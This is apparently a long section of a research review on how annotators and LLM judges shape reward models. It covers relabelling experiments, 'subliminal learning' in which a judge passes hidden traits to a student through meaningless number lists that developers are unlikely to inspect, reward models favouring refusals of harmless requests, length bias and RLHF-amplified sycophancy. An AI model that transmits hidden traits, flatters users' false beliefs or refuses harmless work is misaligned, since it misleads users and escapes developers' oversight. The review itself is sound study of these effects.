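The audits cover judges and preference leakage concerns policies, so neither isolates what a reward model learns from its annotator. That requires training the reward model twice on the same pairs, once with each annotator's labels. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. Both conversation datasets came from HH-RLHF. They had the largest PaLM 2 model relabel the training pairs, trained a small PaLM 2 model as the reward model, and tested the reward models against people's choices on new pairs.

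| Task | Trained on people's labels | Trained on PaLM 2's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The reward models trained on people's labels predicted people's preferences better than those trained on PaLM 2's labels on all three tasks. For summaries, the two reward models had slightly different starting points, but a gap of 4.5 or 6.3 points remained when they shared the same one. The gap on helpfulness is almost three times the 2.8 points that InstructGPT's reward models lost on labellers from outside their training groups. Switching from people to PaLM 2 therefore seems to have been a bigger change than switching between groups of OpenAI's contractors, although the datasets and models differ too much for a precise comparison.

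On the two conversation tasks, the reward models trained on PaLM 2's labels also agreed with people about as often as PaLM 2 did, which is what one would expect if a reward model mainly copies its annotator. PaLM 2 had matched people's choices on 69.1% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs.

But the difference largely disappeared when new human evaluators compared the resulting policies. They preferred summaries from the policy trained with PaLM 2's labels to those from the policy trained with people's labels 50% of the time, and its helpful replies 52% of the time. They judged 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for the other policy. So a reward model can be considerably worse at predicting one group of annotators' preferences and still produce a policy that other people rate at least as highly.

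Part of the explanation must be that the reward models were tested on human labels, which favoured the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues point out that accuracy on such a test may not reflect how useful a reward model is. An average of 50% could also hide real differences between the policies. The researchers read the summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes made up plausible details, while the other sometimes wrote run-on sentences. They found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence in a blind comparison of 70 examples, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference.

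A more recent relabelling experiment shows more clearly what changed in the reward model. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B relabel pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. For each pair, a small model picked five safety rules from a list of 100, and Llama rated both answers on those rules. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels, then tested both on the safety part of RewardBench. The results below are for 5,000 training pairs.

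| Type of test pair | Correct choice | Trained on people's labels | Trained on Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a chatbot shouldn't answer | Refusal | 72.8% | 90.1% |
| Requests for dangerous content | Refusal | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Requests for offensive content | Refusal | 99.0% | 100% |
| Other unsafe requests | Refusal | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound unsafe | Helpful answer | 94.0% | 89.6% |
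| All pairs | | 91.2% | 93.7% |

Llama's labels gave the higher total, and Li, Gao and colleagues see this as a sign that their method could improve on human annotation. But the reward model trained on Llama's labels also favoured refusals more, even of harmless requests, with both 1,000 and 2,000 training pairs. This looks at least partly like a different attitude to risk that the reward model took over from Llama.

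The labelling criterion may have changed along with the annotator. If the sample contained any of HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, people had judged those for helpfulness, while Llama applied rules about safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak experiment on the same dataset showed how much such a difference can matter.

### Swapping one LLM judge for another

Few experiments compare reward models trained on different LLM judges' labels for the same pairs. In one that does, Lee and colleagues replaced the largest PaLM 2 judge with the smallest, and the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices between summaries fell from 74.2% to 66.4%. The drop was smaller for the resulting policy, whose summaries people preferred to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the larger judge. Chance could explain that difference (p = 0.07).

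The small judge had agreed with people on only 62.7% of a sample of easier pairs, where the human annotator was confident, so the reward model trained on its labels seems to have outperformed it. This could happen if many of the judge's mistakes were random, because random errors do little harm to reward models.

Changing the judge's instructions can matter as much as changing the judge. When Lee and colleagues asked the large PaLM 2 model only which summary was better, its labels produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy. When they gave it detailed criteria and asked it to reason first, the reward model's accuracy fell to 74.2%, even though the labels agreed with people slightly more often. People still preferred the policy trained using the detailed instructions.

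Li, Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that an LLM judge's effect on a reward model depends on both the judge and its prompt. In a separate experiment with 1,000 pairs, they trained reward models on GPT-4's direct choices and on Llama's ratings under various sets of rules. The reward model trained on GPT-4's labels had a safety score of 93.4%. Those trained on Llama's labels scored 92.9% when Llama always applied the same five randomly chosen rules, 93.9% when it applied all 100, and 95.1% when the small model picked the rules for each pair. Changing Llama's rules thus shifted the score by up to 2.2 points, and the score from GPT-4's labels fell within that range.

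If the criteria are strict enough, the choice of judge may hardly matter. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset of legal answers that GPT-OSS-120B labelled for faithfulness, correctness, completeness and whether the model should have answered. A fixed procedure then turned these labels into preferences. When three models from other companies relabelled all 2,400 answers, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and only 1.2% reversed. The rest presumably became ties or dropped out. A reward model trained on any of the four judges' labels would probably have learned much the same thing.

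This is the best evidence against the view that every LLM judge's labels carry a strong bias of its own, but it comes from a field where a judge can check an answer against fixed requirements. Preference leakage was likewise weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, and stronger on writing. Agreement among the four judges also can't rule out a bias they all share, like the preference for varied citations that Hou and colleagues found in all four of their own judges.

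### Better scores on whose test?

Reward models and judges trained on LLM labels sometimes score higher on benchmarks than those trained on human labels. These scores aren't strong evidence that LLM labels teach the task better, because benchmarks aren't neutral. Their correct choices also come from annotators' labels or from a rule the benchmark's designers chose.

Lee and colleagues tested reward models against the choices of the human annotators who had labelled the training data, and the models trained on human labels scored higher. Li, Gao and colleagues tested against rules about when to refuse, and the model trained on Llama's safety ratings scored higher. That second ranking depended on how the test's designers balanced caution against helpfulness. Refusal was the correct choice in 490 of the 740 test pairs, and on those the model trained on Llama's labels scored about 6 points higher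 than the one trained on human labels. On the 250 harmless requests, it scored 4.4 points lower. The model trained on human labels would have scored higher overall if harmless requests had made up more than about 58% of the test, instead of 34%.

Whether human or model-generated labels work better can also depend on the type of model trained on them. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) compared preferences generated by a language model with human labels from HelpSteer2 as training data for an LLM judge, not for an ordinary reward model. The human labels didn't lead to a better score on RewardBench. But according to the paper, other researchers trained ordinary reward models on the same human labels and got slightly better results on that benchmark.

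A single judge can supply both the training labels and the test labels, as GPT-OSS-120B did for the legal dataset. A reward model that had copied the judge's quirks would then score higher for it. The paper's comparison with the three other judges limits this worry, since 94.9% of the test set preferences stayed the same, but most benchmarks don't include such a check.

A high benchmark score also doesn't show that a model will be a good annotator. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares two annotators for new preference data: a prompted Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a much smaller reward model that scored higher on RewardBench 2. In early experiments, policies fine-tuned on Skywork's labels were significantly worse, so the researchers chose Qwen. They normally fine-tuned with DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. The paper doesn't establish why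 Skywork's labels did worse.

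## Can a judge's traits pass through labels on meaningless text?

A language model acting as a judge can pass a trait to another model just by choosing between lists of numbers unrelated to the trait. The effect is small, and so far it has appeared only when the judge and the model being trained started from the same pretrained model. Developers can see some judge biases in the answers, such as a preference for length, and correct for them, but they would be unlikely to check lists of numbers for a trait such as a love of cats.

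### Learning from a teacher's numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mention them, which they called subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the rest. They then ask the student, without the instruction about cats, to name its favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained students on 25,800 such sequences. A student that learned through a very small add-on to its weights named the cat 87% of the time, while one that could change all its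 weights did so 3% of the time.

The best explanation so far depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, consider a teacher that was fine-tuned to prefer cats. The fine-tuning moved its weights slightly in one direction, which also slightly changed the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by moving partly in the same direction, and this also moves it towards preferring cats. If the student starts with different weights, the changes that reproduce the numbers may have no connection with cats.

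Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models whose pretraining differed in controlled ways. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker.

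Skills show the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved at counting letters, from about 27% accuracy to 59.8%. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights, and largely disappeared when the student's general instructions changed between training and testing. They concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA, which trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues corrected part of this result by tuning the learning rate separately for each size of add-on, and Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model. The effect is therefore real but sensitive to training details. Feng and colleagues also found that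 penalties meant to keep a student close to its starting point can strengthen the effect, so developers can't rely on them to prevent it.

### A judge that only chooses

In these experiments the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, whereas an annotator usually only chooses between texts. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choices alone can pass on a trait. A student with no special instructions wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge instructed to love a certain animal then picked the best and worst list, and the researchers trained the student on these pairs with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. The student and judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B.

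Training on number lists might change a model's favourite animal regardless of which judge chose them. To rule this out, the researchers trained another copy of the student with every label swapped, so that the judge's worst list counted as the winner. Both copies saw the same lists, so if the numbers alone were responsible, their preferences should have shifted the same way. The table shows how far each copy's preference for the judge's animal shifted relative to a control trained on a neutral judge's choices.

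| Judge's animal | Labels as given | Labels swapped | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

The two copies moved in opposite directions for cats and lions, as expected if the labels carried the preference, but there was little effect for pandas. The paper gives no unit for these shifts, so their signs and relative sizes are more informative than the numbers. It also reports only one normal and one swapped model per animal, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. A second round of labelling and DPO narrowed the gap for all three animals, but fine-tuning the student on the preferred lists instead widened it.

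The judge in this experiment was unusual in ways that favoured transfer. The researchers ranked the lists by how much more probable the instruction to love cats made each one, rather than by asking the judge for its opinion. The labels therefore reflected almost nothing except the effect of the instruction, whereas an ordinary judge's labels also reflect everything else it responds to. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as carrying one bit per comparison, but picking the best and worst of five lists can convey up to 4.3 bits.

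In a preliminary test closer to ordinary practice, the judge saw two lists and had to name the one that better matched its "inner preferences". These labels transmitted little of the judge's preference. If they had worked, the normally trained copy should have favoured the judge's animal more than the swapped copy did on most of the 50 test questions. It did so on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge already fine-tuned to have a preference gave better results for lions and pandas but not for cats. The complete reversal for cats suggests that a training run can shift a model's answers to all the questions together. This also matters for the main results, because agreement across 50 questions to one model is then much weaker evidence than agreement across 50 models.

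### Scores during reinforcement learning

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) repeated their training runs many times and used a method closer to RLHF. Their students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of either numbers or invented words. For each prompt, a student wrote eight lists, a judge scored them, and the training algorithm made the lists with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the log of the probability that it would have written the list itself. Again, there was no separate reward model.

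This training changes a student's preferences among animals for many reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair had the same starting weights and prompts, but one had a judge that preferred elephants, for example, and the other had a judge that preferred tigers. After 80 training steps, they compared how far each student had moved towards "elephant" and away from "tiger".

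The researchers tested every combination of two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which gave 48 settings. They excluded two because the student wrote too few valid lists, and found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate. That rate is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positive findings. In all 17, students moved towards their own judge's animal, and six of the 17 used lists of only numbers. Under a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between the settings, only ten pass, even at a looser 10% rate.

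Hidden meaning in the lists doesn't explain these results. In one setting, the student wrote words such as "squishy" and "gooey", and the judge that loved slugs rewarded them, but the other 16 settings still pass.

Kim and Choi also split the reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the difference between them. When they trained on the average alone in two settings, the transfer disappeared, although the students moved about as far from their starting point as before and still followed the format. This confirms that the effect comes from the difference between the judges, but the test is not very demanding, because both students in a pair receive identical rewards and have no systematic reason to diverge. Doubling the difference should have strengthened the transfer, but the estimated transfer rose in one setting and fell in the other, and chance could explain both changes.

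### Why a number list can move a preference

The same weights produce a model's number lists and its answers about animals. A small change that makes "elephant" more likely will therefore also make some number lists slightly more likely and others less. The connection works in both directions, so rewarding the right lists pushes the student towards elephants. For the first training step, Kim and Choi write this as

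half the difference between the two students' shifts towards elephants ≈ η × sum over lists of d × k

Here η is the learning rate, d is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for a list, and k measures how much more likely the list becomes when the student moves towards elephants and away from tigers. Since d averages zero for each prompt, the sum is proportional to the covariance of d and k. A trait passes when the student's weights connect elephants with the lists that the elephant judge scores higher than the tiger judge does.

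In this invented example, the same judges score four lists for two different students:

| List | d | k for the first student | k for the second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | +3 | +3 |
| B | +0.2 | +1 | −3 |
| C | −0.2 | −1 | +3 |
| D | −0.2 | −3 | −3 |

The products add up to 1.6 for the first student, so it moves towards elephants, but they add up to zero for the second, so it doesn't. The scores reflect the judges' preference equally in both cases, but the second student's weights connect elephants with different lists.

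Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail. In the first, which they call emission, the judge's preference has to affect its scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 settings. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Being told to love an animal also made judges slightly prefer larger or smaller numbers, but this preference was unrelated to the animal's real size.

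Second, the affected scores have to line up with the student's own connections, as in the example. This alignment, called absorption, varied much more. Across 40 animal pairs with instructed judges, including some outside the main experiment, absorption correlated with the final transfer at 0.63.

In the third stage, transfer, the small pushes have to accumulate over the 80 steps. They may not, because the student writes different lists as it changes, and the alignment can weaken or reverse. In the last stage, behaviour, the changed probabilities have to affect the answers the student gives.

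The scheme explains much of the pattern after the fact, but it predicts individual results poorly. Predictions based on absorption about which settings would show established transfer were right 57% of the time, while always predicting "none" would have been right 61%.

### A preference, or just a word?

A judge instructed to love elephants also has the word "elephant" in its context the whole time. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with only animal-loving teachers can't show whether the teachers pass on a preference or the concept of the animal.

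Kim and Choi's results suggest that what looks like a judge's taste reaching the student may partly be a side effect of mentioning an animal in the judge's instructions. They changed the instruction's wording in six settings. Transfer occurred in five with "You love", in three with "You hate" and in two with the neutral "You have read about". In another test, the two judges' instructions named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked. The effect on the judges' scores fell to a fifth or less of its original size.

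### How large the effect is

In the settings with established transfer, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between paired students. If one student were equally likely to name either animal, the other would name its judge's favourite about 51.7% of the time. Shifts unrelated to the judge's animal were 1.4 to 8.5 times as large.

Such small changes often left the students' actual answers the same. When the researchers sampled answers in twelve settings, the students chose the judge's favourite animal more often in two, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the twelve tests.

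Kim and Choi also tested traits that developers have more reason to worry about. They gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers and had them score lists that contained none of those words. After 80 steps, six of the twelve settings showed an established effect, but in two of those six the student had moved away from the judge's trait. When students chose between descriptions of themselves, their choices shifted toward the judge's trait by at most one percentage point.

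### Judges built on another model

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. Qwen scored Llama's lists and Llama scored Qwen's, and none of the 46 settings met their standard for transfer. The judges' preferences still affected their scores in 45 settings, but they favoured different lists from the student's own judge. The average effect was close to zero, though the margin of error includes effects up to about a third as large as with the student's own model.

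Belonging to the same model family wasn't enough for transfer either. The researchers tried larger judges with 8 billion parameters, from both families, in eight settings where transfer had worked, and found no transfer in any of the 16 combinations. Models that share more of their training may be more alike. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one tuned to follow instructions and one to reason at length. Each version's internal representation of a trait helped predict the text the other wrote under that trait's influence, though less well for numbers than for ordinary text.

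### What this means for ordinary labelling

Most preference labelling lacks the conditions that made these experiments work. The judge is usually larger than the model in training and often comes from another company, as when GPT-4 labels data for a Llama model. It gives a verdict or a rating, and the answers differ in quality. Those differences should influence the labels far more than an accidental association does. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect, even though the lists had no quality to judge. Developers who have a model score its own answers have more reason for concern, because the judge and the student start with the same weights.

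Neither study trained a separate reward model, so they don't show whether one would learn a judge's hidden traits. A reward model could easily learn from labels that a judge prefers larger numbers. It might also start to give higher scores to answers that praise elephants if it shares the judge's base model, for the same reason that applies to the student, but nobody appears to have tested this. A reward model can also inherit values from its base model without any help from the labels. Even if its scores for answers about animals stayed the same, the reward model could pass the judge's ranking of number lists on to a policy, which might then acquire the trait if the policy's weights were similar enough to the judge's.

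Text with real content can carry traits between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues review experiments in which a teacher's preference passed to other models through the teacher's answers to everyday questions, even after filtering. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and LLM judges could often identify. Li, Sun and colleagues used judges and students from different companies, so the preference leakage they measured after DPO probably worked in a similar way, through style.

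*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) provides the clearest example with preference data. The researchers selected 25,000 pairs from a public dataset of about 740,000 to make models more inclined to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. The pairs looked unrelated to flattery, but all five models trained on them with DPO became more inclined to agree, including four unrelated to the model used to select the pairs. A random selection from the same dataset had a smaller effect.

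## Which quirks come from the reward model itself?

A reward model can favour a feature that its annotator doesn't care about, or favour it more strongly than the annotator does. This could happen through exaggeration, where the labels slightly favour a feature such as length and training turns this into a strong preference. It could also happen through inheritance, where the reward model keeps a preference from its base model because training on the labels didn't remove it. Controlled experiments show that inheritance happens. The evidence for exaggeration is weaker than it looks, partly because the best-known study misdescribes who labelled its data.

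### Pairs that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as lists), technical jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored the same pairs. Two of the models were built on Gemma and two on Llama, and all four were trained on the Skywork-Reward mixture.

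The researchers used two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of the three people choose different versions. If people choose the longer version in 34 of 100 pairs and the model chooses it in 60, miscalibration is at least 26%. It is higher if the model also rejects the longer version in some of the pairs where people choose it.

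Those numbers are close to the real ones. People's skew for length was 33.7%, compared with 60.1% for the reward models, and their skew for jargon was 20.9%, compared with 47.5%. But the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Across the five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. Miscalibration averaged 39.4%.

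Part of that 39.4% reflects disagreement among the human judges. The agreement figures in Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the usable length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less if they could also call a tie, as these judges could. No model can reliably match a majority vote that is so close to chance. This affects skew less because skew is averaged over 100 pairs. The judges were far more consistent on vagueness, where 57% of votes were unanimous, but those judges were three of the paper's authors, who knew what they were testing. Prolific workers judged the other four features.

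### Who made the "human" choices?

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The paper describes these as human choices and concludes that reward models turn mild human tendencies into excessive reliance on surface features.

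However, people made few of these choices. Liu and colleagues list GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM as the annotators for 83% of the Skywork-Reward mixture. WildGuardMix pairs make up nearly half of the rest, and a rule about refusals decided the winner in those. The rule relied on labels for whether a prompt was harmful and whether an answer refused it. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *WildGuard* that GPT-4 checked these labels for the training set's generated answers, and that people audited a sample of only 500 items.

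People judged the quality of both answers only in the remaining 7,221 pairs, which come from HelpSteer2 and make up about 9% of the mixture. The four reward models used a later version of the mixture with about 5,000 fewer pairs, which hardly changes this share. If the 2,500 pairs were typical of the mixture, people judged fewer than 250 of them. The 65.5% figure therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's choices.

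The reward models clearly differ from the study's human judges, but they may have copied ArmoRM and GPT-4 quite accurately. If ArmoRM also prefers the longer version in about 60% of the rewritten pairs, the reward models learned their annotator's preference without exaggerating it. Running ArmoRM on those pairs would be easy, but the paper doesn't report that test.

One result does suggest that reward models exaggerate annotators' preferences. Length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same correlation with winning in the training data as they did when people judged the rewritten pairs, so there is no obvious preference for these features in the labels. But ordinary pairs differ in many ways. If vague answers also tend to be less accurate, an annotator who likes vagueness might still reject most of them, and the preference would not show up in the correlation. A reward model could still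 learn it from pairs whose answers were equally accurate.

### Training against the feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the preferences by training on counter-examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, which taught the reward model to associate the feature with losing. Training on 500 to 1,000 counter-examples per feature, plus 250 ordinary pairs for structure and jargon, reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed scores on RewardBench.

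| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The whole improvement came from jargon and vagueness. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had not been overrating the feature, so the counter-examples pushed them further from people's preferences. In effect, the developer acted as another annotator who always dislikes the feature. The method's success also doesn't show where a preference came from, because counter-examples would reduce it whether it came from the annotator, the base model or the training process.

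*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrected five reward models without retraining them. It finds the direction in a model's internal representation that varies with a feature such as length, then reduces the final layer's reliance on that direction. It chooses which features to correct by checking how strongly each one influences scores on a new dataset. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. Fine-tuning on rewritten pairs, an approach similar to counter-example training, raised it only to 54.5%.

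Because BiasReducer changes only the final layer, these models must already have represented some information about quality that the final layer underused. This fits the idea that style reduces the influence of quality on the scores, but the final layer could also have learned its weights from annotators who cared about style.

The gains were larger on a test set built from human votes that conflict with style, where the accuracy of a reward model based on Mistral rose from 20% to 56%. The low starting accuracy is not evidence that the model exaggerated people's preference for style. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, even a reward model that has learned this preference exactly will score poorly on a test that includes only the other 40%.

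### Length in older reward models

Concern about exaggeration grew out of work on length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from Llama 7B on three datasets labelled in different ways. People labelled WebGPT, a set of answers to general questions. Stack used upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. RLCD had no annotator, because its creators prompted a language model to write a good answer and a bad one. The researchers also trained on balanced versions of the datasets, made by removing pairs until longer answers won as often as shorter ones for any given difference in length.

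| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Length strongly predicted the WebGPT reward model's scores, although people only slightly favoured longer answers. This could happen without the model overrating length, if it underrates quality. Suppose that quality shifts an annotator's scores by a typical amount of 1.0 and length shifts them by 0.25, independently of quality. Length then has a correlation of 0.24 with the annotator's scores. If a reward model learns the length preference exactly but reflects differences in quality at only a quarter of their true strength, length has a correlation of 0.71 with the model's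 scores.

The balanced WebGPT data support this reading. Once length no longer helped to predict the winner, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length. Whatever the cause, a policy will still learn to write more, because that is the easiest way to raise its score.

RLCD is harder to explain. Balancing left its correlation almost unchanged, so the overall advantage of longer answers in the labels can't have been the main cause. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models made confident predictions on only a small share of the training pairs, and that these predictions, even the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. They suspect that a few easy examples teach the model to rely on length.

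Another of their experiments suggests that the annotators were only partly responsible for the correlation with length. The researchers added pairs that ranked an answer to the question above an answer to a different question. These pairs contained no new information about how annotators choose between two relevant answers, yet the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

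Training a policy on the WebGPT reward model more than doubled the average answer length, from 100 tokens to 230. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from answers scoring better than earlier answers of the same length. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a longer target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Such a comparison therefore can't be used to distinguish a good reward model from one that only measures length. It doesn't prove that the learned reward was useless, because the judges may have favoured longer answers themselves.

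### Sycophancy and policy training

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a policy can become far more sycophantic than its annotators' choices would suggest, even if the reward model learns those choices perfectly. They consider prompts in which a user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake.

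Shapira and colleagues prove that, across pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, the agreeing answer's average lead in the reward model's scores equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer it. The proof assumes that annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, that data are unlimited and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Under these conditions, the reward model copies the annotators' lean without exaggerating it, and the amplification comes from policy training.

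Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives it a reward lead of 0.2. If the starting policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the ideal policy agrees 65% of the time. If the starting policy agrees only 1% of the time, the ideal policy agrees only 7% of the time. The same reward lead therefore produces less sycophancy when the starting policy already gives the correct answer with high probability.

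Counting votes can give the wrong idea of which way the policy will move. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth. It wins most pairs and 54% of all votes, yet the correcting answers have the higher average score, because the score gap in the tenth pair is larger than the other nine gaps combined. Weak policy training would then reduce sycophancy. Strong training depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on the average, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores could make it increase sycophancy instead.

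Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on public reward models. For each question containing a false belief, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a policy write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

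This supports their account of the policy stage, but it doesn't trace the scores to annotators. They did not examine the votes behind these public reward models, and the proof assumes away both imperfect learning and inheritance from the base model. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results are at least compatible with faithful copying, since their reward models chose sycophantic answers no more often than people did. (The LLM judges they tested were different, choosing such answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.)

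Shapira and colleagues also suggest two reasons annotators might favour agreement. Some may find a supportive answer more pleasant, while others may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as workers did for HH-RLHF. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

### Preferences left over from the base model

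Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this difference was systematic.

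A reward model can score any answer, so researchers can use it to rank a long list of single-word answers to a question. Christian and colleagues did this with ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The words came from a psychological dictionary of two kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

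Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The preference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers from the full vocabulary. They averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

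The language models underlying such reward models already showed the same difference. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each word as an answer. Llama favoured agency words and Gemma favoured communion words, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the original pretrained versions, which had no preference training.

The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and training settings for both. They trained one reward model from each base on about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

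In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 training steps, and then stopped narrowing. Across all the runs, the source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models were trained on the same labels, so the annotators can't explain why they differed.

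More data did not always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. In an exploratory test, a reward model based on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both other models after training on more than 100,000 pairs. Public Llama-based and Gemma-based models trained on over 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap. Their developers had used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

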